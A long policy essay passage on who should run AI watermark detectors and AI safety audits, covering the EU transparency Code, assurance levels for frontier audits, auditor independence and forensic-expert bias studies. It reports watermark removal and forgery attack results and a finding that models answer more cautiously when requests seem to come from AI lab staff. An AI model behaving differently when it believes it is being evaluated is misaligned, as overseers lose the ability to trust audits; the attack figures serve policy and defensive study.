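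Later work has not removed the trade-off. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no cryptographic scheme is yet fast, publicly checkable and robust to editing. It describes one 2025 successor as impractical for text that leaves the model few choices. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) offers more limited openness, in which the developer marks a text for a group of checkers who each have their own key. These checkers would not have to rely on the developer's detector, but the developer would still choose who they are.

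### How much a public detector helps an attacker

Developers keep detectors private partly because an attacker could use one to see which edits work. Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much this helps an attacker. They had an open model write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from an online forum, then tried to remove the watermarks and to forge them on human-written answers. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Aaronson's scheme, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

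| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of the text | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no answer | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing removes most of these watermarks without any help from a detector, so keeping the detector secret does little to prevent removal. With a yes-or-no answer, an attacker can see when to stop rephrasing, which helps somewhat with removal but hardly at all with forgery. Token-by-token scores are much more dangerous. An overall score is almost as bad, because an attacker can remove one word at a time and see how the score changes.

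These results strengthen the case for a public website that reports only whether it has found a watermark and limits how often each person can use it. They don't support publishing the whole key. But the developer would still run the test, and the patient would still have to upload the medical record.

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. TextSeal, Meta's scheme, has two keys and picks one at random for each token, so Meta could release one key and keep the other secret. Anyone could then test for the public half on their own computer, and a website could run several companies' public detectors without asking each company for access.

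A forger who uses the public key raises the public score but leaves the private score roughly where it was. The company can therefore look at the difference,

*T* = *S*(public) − *S*(private)

which should be close to zero if nobody has tampered with the text. To judge whether a difference is suspicious, the software randomly swaps the two scores at each token many times and counts how often chance produces a difference as large.

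This catches careless forgers, but more careful ones can often get past it. In the hardest test, attackers who knew about the second check replaced up to a fifth of the words in human-written answers while trying to keep the two scores from differing too much. Almost all of their forgeries fooled the public detector, and at the best setting 44.7% also passed both of the company's private tests.

The researchers call the added risk "real but bounded". That seems fair for someone checking whether an AI agent wrote a routine message, since few people would bother to forge one. It is much less reassuring for a writer whose enemies want to make an honest article look machine-written. The writer would need the company to run the private tests, and even those might not help.

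The public detector, which checks for only half of the watermark, also misses more marked texts. After ordinary rephrasing, it missed 92.3% of them, while the detector with both keys missed 82.0%.

### Proving a result without revealing the key

A developer could keep the whole key secret and still give people a reason to believe its watermark test result by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses such a proof to show that a developer has run the test correctly.

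The developer first publishes a hash of its key, called a commitment, which fixes the key without revealing it. When someone submits a text, the developer runs the detector and produces a proof that covers hashing the key with the preceding tokens, comparing each result with a fixed threshold and adding up the scores. Anyone can check the proof against the published commitment. If the developer tried to disown a harmful text by testing it with a different key, the proof would fail.

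The method works with SynthID-Text and other schemes, but a developer couldn't simply add it to a watermark already in use. Duan and colleagues replace the usual random-number function with hashes that are easier to prove things about, and the model has to use the same hashes when it generates text. The proofs also take a lot of computation, because SynthID-Text typically gives each token thirty scores and a 200-token text requires proofs for nearly 6,000 scores. To reduce the work, the software can divide the text into chunks and fold the proofs together. Duan and colleagues judge the remaining computation small enough for a commercial service.

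A proof would settle a dispute about whether the company had followed its own procedure. It would not show that the procedure has a low error rate, and the company could still refuse to provide a proof. An outsider could at least check that the company is using the key it committed to, by generating some text with the model and asking for a proof that the text carries the mark.

The proof also makes the text's total score public, and the Meta and Maryland results show how useful that is to an attacker. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show an auditor that its detector meets a certified threshold. A proof that a text had passed the threshold, without revealing its exact score, would give an attacker less information.

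### Untrained users

A public tool will also reach people who take a weak watermark result as proof of cheating, or a valid signature as proof that a picture is truthful. *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that viewers may put too much trust in records from products with weak security, and that validators may confuse people by displaying the security level in different ways. Golaszewski and colleagues add that some C2PA promoters have overstated what the technology can do.

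Better design could prevent some of these mistakes. A validator could display "Nikon's key signed this file" instead of "valid", and it could warn the user when it hasn't checked for revocation. A text detector could withhold a result when a passage is too short.

But if only approved organisations can use the tool, the people they accuse have no way to respond. If a university flags an essay, a student with access to the same detector could test earlier drafts, or run it on a hundred essays written before ChatGPT existed and see how many it flags. Some students would use the detector to edit out a real watermark, but the Meta and Maryland figures suggest that a paraphrasing tool would usually remove it anyway.

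## The case for developer-run tools with access set by law

The developer would keep the key to itself and go on running the detector, but legislators would decide who may use the detector, what it may cost and what happens to the texts people submit. A student accused of using AI could then get an essay tested, and the company could no longer turn away people whose findings might embarrass it.

The EU has tried this in its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The main power the Code takes from developers is choosing who may ask for a check. Anyone can check a picture, video or recording, but developers can still limit the text detector to experts and decide who counts as one. They also keep the key, usually run the test, and measure their own error rates.

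### Article 50 and the Code

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The article does not specify who must be able to detect the mark, so on a narrow reading, a company could comply with a detector that only its own staff could use.

The Code rules out that reading for companies that sign it. Six independent experts led the drafting and consulted more than 180 participants, according to the European Commission's explanatory page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They published the final text on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. By 18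 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for AI providers, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with Article 50. For signatories, the European Commission says enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), expected approval to create a presumption of compliance. That goes further than the Code, under which adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a regulator could still decide that a signatory's detector falls short.

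Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026 to new AI systems and since 2 December to those already on the market. The Code covers only provenance marks. A separate EU code for general-purpose AI models has a chapter on safety and security.

### Choosing who may ask

The Code requires a company to give the public a free detector if the public may come across its system's output. The company can restrict access to the detector if only a limited group will see the output and effective safeguards stop it from spreading further, as with some professional software.

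A company with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. But no signatory can charge for or cap requests from groups such as regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and civil society organisations.

The rules are looser for free-form text, such as a paragraph pasted into an email. Because watermark results for such text may mislead people, a company can limit the detector to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The newspaper editor and a university should qualify, but the writer the editor suspects and the student the university accuses probably don't.

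This restriction is supposed to last only until "more reliable and robust detection mechanisms" have emerged and become the state of the art. The Code sets no date and doesn't name anyone to decide when that has happened.

The condition is also poorly matched to its purpose. A detector that wrongly flagged only one human text in 100,000 would rarely get innocent people into trouble, but it would not be robust if it lost the watermark whenever someone paraphrased a marked text. Paraphrasing removed most watermarks in the experiments at Meta and the University of Maryland, and it may always do so. If companies wait for a watermark that survives it, the temporary exception could last indefinitely. A limit based on the false positive rate alone would make more sense, and judging by Mistral's published figures, some detectors might soon meet one.

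The company that runs the detector also verifies the experts. The Code calls for "appropriate access controls and safeguards" but contains no criteria for judging an application, no deadline for answering it and no appeal.

### Running the test and keeping the key

A signatory can provide its detector as a public specification, as software or as a cloud service. The choice affects who runs the test.

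With a public specification, anyone can build a detector, as they already can for C2PA's signed metadata, because checking a signature takes no secret. Software that runs on the editor's own computer would let the editor test an article without sending it to anyone. But to detect a watermark like Claude's, the software would need to contain the secret key, and a skilled user could extract it. Meta's idea of publishing one of TextSeal's two keys would suit local software better. For the text watermarks now in use, the obvious choice is a cloud service, where the developer runs the test.

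The Code requires a company to delete each text it receives immediately after the test and bars it from keeping a verbatim copy, though the company can retain some traffic records for security. A patient who submits a medical record still has to trust the company to obey these rules. The Code encourages companies to accept a scrambled version of the text that hides its meaning, where technically possible.

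Users can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which must include at least a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and the time. Suppose a university shows this file to a student it has accused of using AI to write an essay. The student can hash the essay and compare the two values. If they match, the university tested that exact essay, and the company's signature shows that the result came from the company. But the file doesn't have to include the detector's threshold or error rate, so the student can't tell from it how reliable the result is.

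The developer keeps the key for as long as it offers the detector. It can replace an old detector only with one that works at least as well and still recognises content the developer marked earlier. If a company built its own detector and stops providing it without a replacement, for instance because the company is closing down, it must make the detector available to the authorities.

That rule is sensible, because marked articles and essays will outlast some of the companies whose models wrote them. However, it gives the old detector only to the authorities, not to the editors and universities that had been using it. Depositing a copy in advance would also be safer, because a failing company may no longer have staff who can carry out a handover.

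### Measuring errors and publishing the results

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover content of varied length and subject, ordinary changes such as paraphrasing and translation, and deliberate attacks. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and signatories use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to.

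This lets a company choose a test that makes its tool look good. OpenAI's detector, for example, misses far more watermarks in edited text than in long, unedited passages. A company that tested mostly on long, unedited essays could report a high detection rate without lying.

A regulator can make a reasoned request for a company's documentation and access to its detector. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets the regulator sees, and the Code doesn't oblige the company to publish its error rates.

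Independent researchers may be able to measure the rates themselves, because the Code entitles them to use detectors "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000. A researcher who submits 100,000 human texts can expect about 100 false flags, with a standard deviation of about 10. That is usually enough to place the true rate between 0.08% and 0.12%. With a limit of 50 checks a day, the same study would take about five and a half years.

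If companies follow this rule, it could matter more than any of the Code's testing requirements. Google's public site bans bulk checking, so Google would have to give researchers another means of access. Companies could still make the research difficult, because the Code encourages them to limit the rate of requests as a defence against attackers and does not stop them from making researchers agree not to publish.

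### The deadline of 2 February 2027

An editor who suspects AI, but has no particular company in mind, has to try one detector after another. Under the Code, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can do so in any of these ways:

- A common access method. Companies accept queries in a standard format, so that one program can pass a text to the relevant detectors and interpret the answers.
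- A signpost. The content carries an extra mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use.
- A shared detector. A group of signatories runs a single service that recognises all their marks, and any other signatory can join.
- Some other method that works about as well.

The second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, video and audio, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. In the final text, this watermark is only one of the options.

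A common access method would save the editor time but could produce more false accusations. If *k* detectors each have a false positive rate of *f*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a human-written text is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is about 9.6%. If each rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 1%. So companies that let one program query all their detectors ought to set stricter thresholds, even though they would then miss more marked texts.

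With a signpost, the editor would need to run only one detector. But anyone who can read the signpost can also tell that the text probably came from a particular company's model, so a signpost open to everyone is effectively a public detector. Companies that want to keep text detection closed will probably prefer one of the other routes. The deadline doesn't require them to give more people access to their text detectors, so an editor could have one convenient program and still need to fill in ten applications for access.

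### California and China

California also requires companies to let the public check whether their AI models made a piece of content. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules, and applies to AI providers with at least a million users, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. The version passed in 2024 covered images, video and audio but not text.

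China gives much of the work to online platforms. According to Verfassungsblog, its rules extend marking and labelling duties to platforms and users as well as AI companies. Under measures that took effect in September 2025, a platform must check for a machine-readable label in an uploaded file's metadata and tell viewers if it finds one. Viewers depend on the platform to check and on the metadata surviving until it does.

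The Chinese approach does address a weakness in the European one. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless they are already suspicious and know where to check. The Code encourages AI companies to get their detectors built into platforms but doesn't require it.

### The first four months

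Public access has started badly. After the two laws took effect, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under California's act. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image made by its own company's generator. Older systems had until December to comply with the EU's marking rule, but California's law applied immediately, so Indicator saw the missing detectors as apparent breaches.

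Self-testing is not enough, because outsiders needed only 243 tests to find that most of the available detectors missed some of their own companies' pictures.

The main dispute over text has been about Claude. The Next Web reported that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August without releasing a detector. Its current private preview appears to be the kind of restricted access the Code allows for text, but it falls short of the free API for everyone that the company announced in August.

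In remarks to EUobserver on 2 December, the day the EU's grace period ended, Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

### Objections from companies

Meta signed the Code but warned against overloading people with labels while creating "additional regulatory complexity for providers" (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Cost is a reasonable worry for a small company, but the Code lets such a company use someone else's watermark and detector, and charge its heaviest users. The cost objection is less convincing from the largest companies, given the volume of checks Google already handles.

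The European Commission replies that the Code imposes nothing beyond the AI Act, which is formally correct because signing the Code is voluntary. But Article 50 doesn't mention free detectors, signed results or a February 2027 deadline, so companies have some reason to feel they agreed to more than the Act spells out.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* makes a different objection, that text watermarking and detection are "early technologies with significant limitations". The Code already makes large allowances for this by letting companies restrict their text detectors and exempting very short texts from watermarking (the threshold is 200 tokens).

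Companies helped shape these allowances. OpenAI says it contributed to the Code's development, along with hundreds of others. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that the experts had discussed the threshold with major providers. That doesn't make the threshold wrong, since short passages are hard to test. But if the technology is immature, people who rely on its results need to know how often it fails. OpenAI has published some of its error rates, and the Code should have required other companies to do the same.

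### Objections from critics

Friedl thinks the Code makes detectors for pictures, video and sound too widely available. People determined to deceive could use the detectors to practise evading them, and they have the most to gain from realistic pictures and recordings. Friedl would prefer a forum, led by a regulator, that regularly reconsiders who gets access. Companies, platforms and researchers would have to take part, whereas the Code's own task force is optional.

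The risk is real, but restricting the detector may not reduce it much. In the Meta and Maryland experiments on text, a yes-or-no answer helped attackers only slightly, although the results may differ for images. Friedl notes that malicious users can remove marks or choose a model that doesn't add them, and argues that the Code should have taken classifiers more seriously for this reason. This is a good argument for classifiers, but it weakens the case for closing the detectors, because if the worst offenders can avoid marks altogether, closure would mainly affect ordinary people who want to check a picture.

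A more serious problem is that companies vet the people who might find fault with them. A researcher who wants to publish the false positive rate of OpenAI's text detector has to apply to OpenAI. A company that disliked the idea could take months to reply instead of refusing. The AI Act allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and the authority can then examine the company's detector. That may eventually help the researcher, but it is too slow for a student with a disciplinary hearing next week.

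Regulators could do the vetting instead. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators already approve the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content, and vet researchers who want data from the largest online platforms. They could keep a similar list of approved users for text detectors, and companies would have to serve everyone on it. The list could also include people accused on the basis of a detector's result, at least for the text in dispute. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so it could make these changes by the middle of 2028, and developers would keep their keys.

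## The case for independent bodies holding the tools

The argument for an independent body starts from the principle that whoever profits from a result should not be the only one able to produce it. If regulators decided who could use a text detector, an accused student could get an essay tested, but the result would still come from the company whose model the student is accused of using. That company may lose customers if its watermark gets too many of them caught. Similarly, a company that reports its new model is safe to release earns money from the release.

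When an AI company tests its own model, its staff decide which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems, and how bad a result must be to delay a launch. Staff working to a deadline can make all of these decisions in the company's favour without meaning to mislead anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest statement of the case for independent bodies, adds that people in a close-knit team may stop voicing their doubts.

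The public can't judge all the evidence for itself because some of it is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A trusted outsider therefore has to examine it on the public's behalf.

An outside auditor can also keep its safety tests secret from the developer. A company that has seen the questions can train its model to pass, so a good auditor needs tests that neither the company nor the public has seen.

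Developers can keep their own tools when independent bodies hold them too. Anthropic, for example, can go on testing Claude as long as somebody else can also test it. But giving an independent body a watermark key adds another place from which the key can leak.

### What counts as an audit

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published *Frontier AI Auditing* with 47 co-authors in January 2026. At the same time, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. AVERI is a think tank and does not plan to sell audits, though it wants to run some pilots.

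The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that could gain from demand for audits, including METR, the testing firm UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer.

An audit, in the paper's sense, must be done by a third party with access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Testing a public chatbot therefore doesn't count as an audit, and neither does a review by the company's own internal audit department.

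The auditor should look at the whole company, because its chatbot might pass every test while its engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A report on the chatbot alone would be accurate but would mislead anyone who took it as an assessment of the company.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit can establish. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the two highest levels assume early investment.

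| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

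Suppose a company claims that its new model can't help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, and that it followed its own safety procedure before release.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests several versions of the model through an API and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also interviews key staff and reads a limited set of internal documents. It takes the company's statements largely at face value, including those about the model's training. The auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks, that the model can reliably help with such attacks. It could easily miss an ability that takes skilled prompting to bring out, or a second model that the company didn't mention.

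At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, examines parts of the training data and logs, reads the records of the release decision and interviews staff from several departments. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. These checks should expose careless work, cherry-picked results and safety rules that staff ignore. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

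At AAL-3, the auditor can examine the inner workings of every model, and any process or decision, over several years. It tracks the company's use of computing power, so a large undisclosed training run should show up as unexplained use. The auditor no longer has to assume that the company is honest, but readers have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. According to the paper, a very sceptical reader still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

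At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may take any opportunity to cheat. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, take samples of hardware apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The United States and China might need this much assurance to trust an agreement on AI safety. Even then, someone could cheat in a way that no inspector had thought of.

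*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer, meaning any whose systems are at most about a year behind the best. It sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, such as those whose systems came within three months of the best in the past year. In January it described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. Most outside evaluators then had no more access than ordinary users.

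Access has improved since then. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). That access looks deep enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also calls for an accredited auditor, and in January the accreditation scheme was still only a recommendation in the paper.

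The two levels of the scheme that are feasible today are good at catching a developer's mistakes but poor at catching its lies. An AAL-2 audit should therefore be useful to a reader who thinks a developer is careless, but one who suspects dishonesty will have to wait for AAL-3, which may take longer than the paper predicts.

### What makes a checker independent

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It builds on a September accord that, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells accredited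 AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but these rules are indeed missing. Readers can partly make up for that by asking their own questions.

- Who employs the checker? METR's researchers work for METR, but those at Anthropic share offices with the people they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The problem predates the desks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, and would bar lead auditors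 from owning shares in the company they audit.

- Who pays? Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Fixing the fee in advance isn't enough, because an auditor may still want the next contract. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to its independence. A specialist firm that audited all six companies, and did nothing else, would get an average of 17% from each.

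- Who chooses the checker and the cases? Under the White House pledge, each company hires its own auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. It can also agree a narrow scope that leaves out its riskiest model. The paper wants standard contracts, and auditors who can widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected.

- Who may publish? Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's earlier reviews, but it can't veto the new ones. It can still require METR to remove information in preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since nobody should publish customers' conversations, and METR's right to object would make an abusive deletion embarrassing.

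- Who can dismiss the checker? Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. This is the most serious of the criticisms, because a checker that fears losing its access may soften its findings even if it is free to publish them. A contract could limit the grounds for ending access, and the paper says auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses information without good reason. But only a law could stop a determined company from showing its auditors the door.

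### Candidates for the role

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have some of the deepest expertise and no shareholders. They are also small; the paper put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. Their main weakness is that they depend on developers' goodwill for access, and sometimes for funding. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them also have friends or former colleagues at the companies that build them, or own shares in them.

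Commercial auditors have more staff and long experience of handling confidential information. Their main weakness is that they want the client to hire them again. They may also sell the client other services, and Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals.

Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, and a legislature could give them the power to demand access. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But most governments struggle to hire and keep technical experts, and state bodies are exposed to political pressure. A government might press its institute to pass a national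 champion's model, or to fail one from a company it has fallen out with.

Surveillance is another danger, because a state evaluator with access to usage logs could pass people's conversations to the police or intelligence services. In the United States, the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines. The task force will not itself audit the companies, but its chairmanship shows how close AI oversight can come to the intelligence agencies.

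Industry consortia can spread the cost and draw on their members' engineers. Their main weakness is that members write their own rules, and C2PA's reliance on companies' own reports is a cautionary example. Rivals can also check each other directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A rival has the skill and a motive to find faults, but it may be lenient if it expects a review in return.

A consortium would probably be better at funding checks than at carrying them out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund with separate management and clear criteria for who qualifies as an assessor. Separate management would also ease the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool money. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions levies, insurers and regulators as other possible sources of funds, but doesn't recommend one over the others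 because there is little evidence on which works best.

The paper favours private auditors under public supervision. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspect their work. An equivalent for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would have board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. This is better than relying on any single body, because the state could guarantee access to the logs without reading them, and the auditors could read them without fear of losing their contracts if they were paid from a common fund.

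Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is sticking to self-regulation, with no such body in prospect. AVERI hopes to do some of such a body's work through "soft pressure", including a stricter standard than the one it helped write for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage discloses donations to AVERI from current and former employees of AI companies and offers of free model use from five developers, though no donor provides most of its money.

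Running a watermark detector takes far less expertise than judging whether a model is concealing its abilities, so more organisations could do it competently.

### Objections

The cost is small for the largest developers, but the paper concedes that a start-up might abandon a product because it couldn't afford even a basic audit. It proposes reserving the expensive levels for the riskiest systems and getting every frontier developer to take part, so that careful ones don't bear the cost alone. The estimates may also be too low. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, $1 million would pay for only about two years of one person's work, which is not much for examining a whole company.

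Scarce expertise is a bigger obstacle. The paper estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI from outside, and developers can pay them much more. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Brundage's reply, in Kahn's report, is to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, safety non-profits and universities. Under the paper's proposals, experts who own shares in a developer could also take part if they disclose their holdings and don't lead the audit. That may be necessary for now, but it gives up some independence to get the expertise. The paper also warns that demand for audits could outrun supply and encourage shoddy work. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will test whether that happens.

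Leaks become more likely as more people see a company's secrets, and an auditor with several clients could carry ideas from one to another. One proposal is to have auditors work on company premises, divide sensitive material among them and make them liable for breaches. Special hardware can also let an auditor test a model without seeing the rest of the system, but Anthropic and Britain's AI institute had tried this only on small models that were not in commercial use. The company isn't supposed to see the auditor's tests either, and a company-issued laptop protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's.

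An audit may also reassure people more than it should. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, thinks outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. People often expect a financial audit to rule out fraud, which auditors don't promise. The paper's remedy is for each audit report to state its assurance level, what it left out and when its conclusions would lapse, for instance if the company changed the model.

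Clear labels can't help if the model's behaviour misled the auditor. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the requests appeared to come from an AI lab's employees. Evaluators who work inside a company may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, unless they disguise who they are.

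*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information for others to act on, so even an accurate report changes nothing by itself. According to Desai, under the White House accord each company's internal teams would deal with the risks an auditor identified, and an independent committee of its board would oversee the findings and the response.

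## Does it matter whom the checker works for? Evidence from forensic laboratories and auditors

Supporters of independent audits expect a checker's employer to affect the result. A developer that tests its own models asks readers to believe that its staff can put the company's interests aside. AI audits are too new to settle the question, but crime laboratories and pollution auditors have faced it for decades, and researchers have run experiments on both.

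Checkers tend to favour whoever hired them, at least where the work calls for judgement. But a checker with no tie to the interested party can still make serious mistakes. The most convincing reforms have combined independence with tests that the checker can't anticipate.

### The 2009 report on American crime laboratories

In 2005 the US Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study forensic science. A committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners reported its findings in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). It found that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link a trace consistently to one person or source. Few published studies measured how often examiners made mistakes. Most jurisdictions didn't require laboratories to be accredited, and judges rarely excluded prosecution experts.

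The committee's fourth recommendation was that Congress create a National Institute of Forensic Science and give it money to help states and cities remove every public forensic laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. The committee argued that scientists working on a particular case sometimes face pressure to sacrifice proper method for speed. The National Academies' *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009) adds that an independent laboratory could set its own budget priorities and would have less conflict between its mission and that of the police.

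This was mostly an argument from incentives. The committee cited an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed their minds about the same print when they saw it in a different context, but said it couldn't assess how large the problem was. It therefore called for research on bias and human error in its fifth recommendation.

Congress never created the institute, so the money for moving laboratories never came. Some cities and states have separate laboratories, but most public crime laboratories in the United States still belong to law-enforcement agencies.

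One of these is the laboratory of the Colorado Bureau of Investigation. *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a former analyst there, accused of cutting corners and ignoring testing protocols, pleaded guilty to four felonies in June. A judge sentenced the analyst to ten years in prison in September. *Colorado crime analyst sentenced to 10 years for manipulating DNA* (Miller, 2026) reports that the tampering upended convictions and led to shorter sentences for some defendants. An analyst who skips steps to save time can do that for any employer, so the misconduct can't simply be blamed on the laboratory's place inside a law-enforcement agency.

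### Experts who knew who was paying

Court records can't show whether a fee changes an expert's mind, because lawyers choose their experts and may hire people who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that field studies can find a pattern of partiality but can't explain it.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day training workshop in return for some paid work on what was supposedly a large batch of files on sexually violent offenders. The experts returned weeks later and met a real attorney, who led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The Association for Psychological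 Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that everyone then received the same four files, which 108 experts scored.

The experts used two standard instruments. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits, such as lack of remorse, which the expert has to judge from the file. The Static-99R mostly adds up points for facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

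Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers expressed the gap as

*d* = (prosecution average − defence average) / standard deviation

and it reached 0.85 in the most extreme comparison. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the meeting with the attorney lasted only 15 minutes, and that prosecution experts' psychopathy scores were about three points higher, on a scale that runs to 40.

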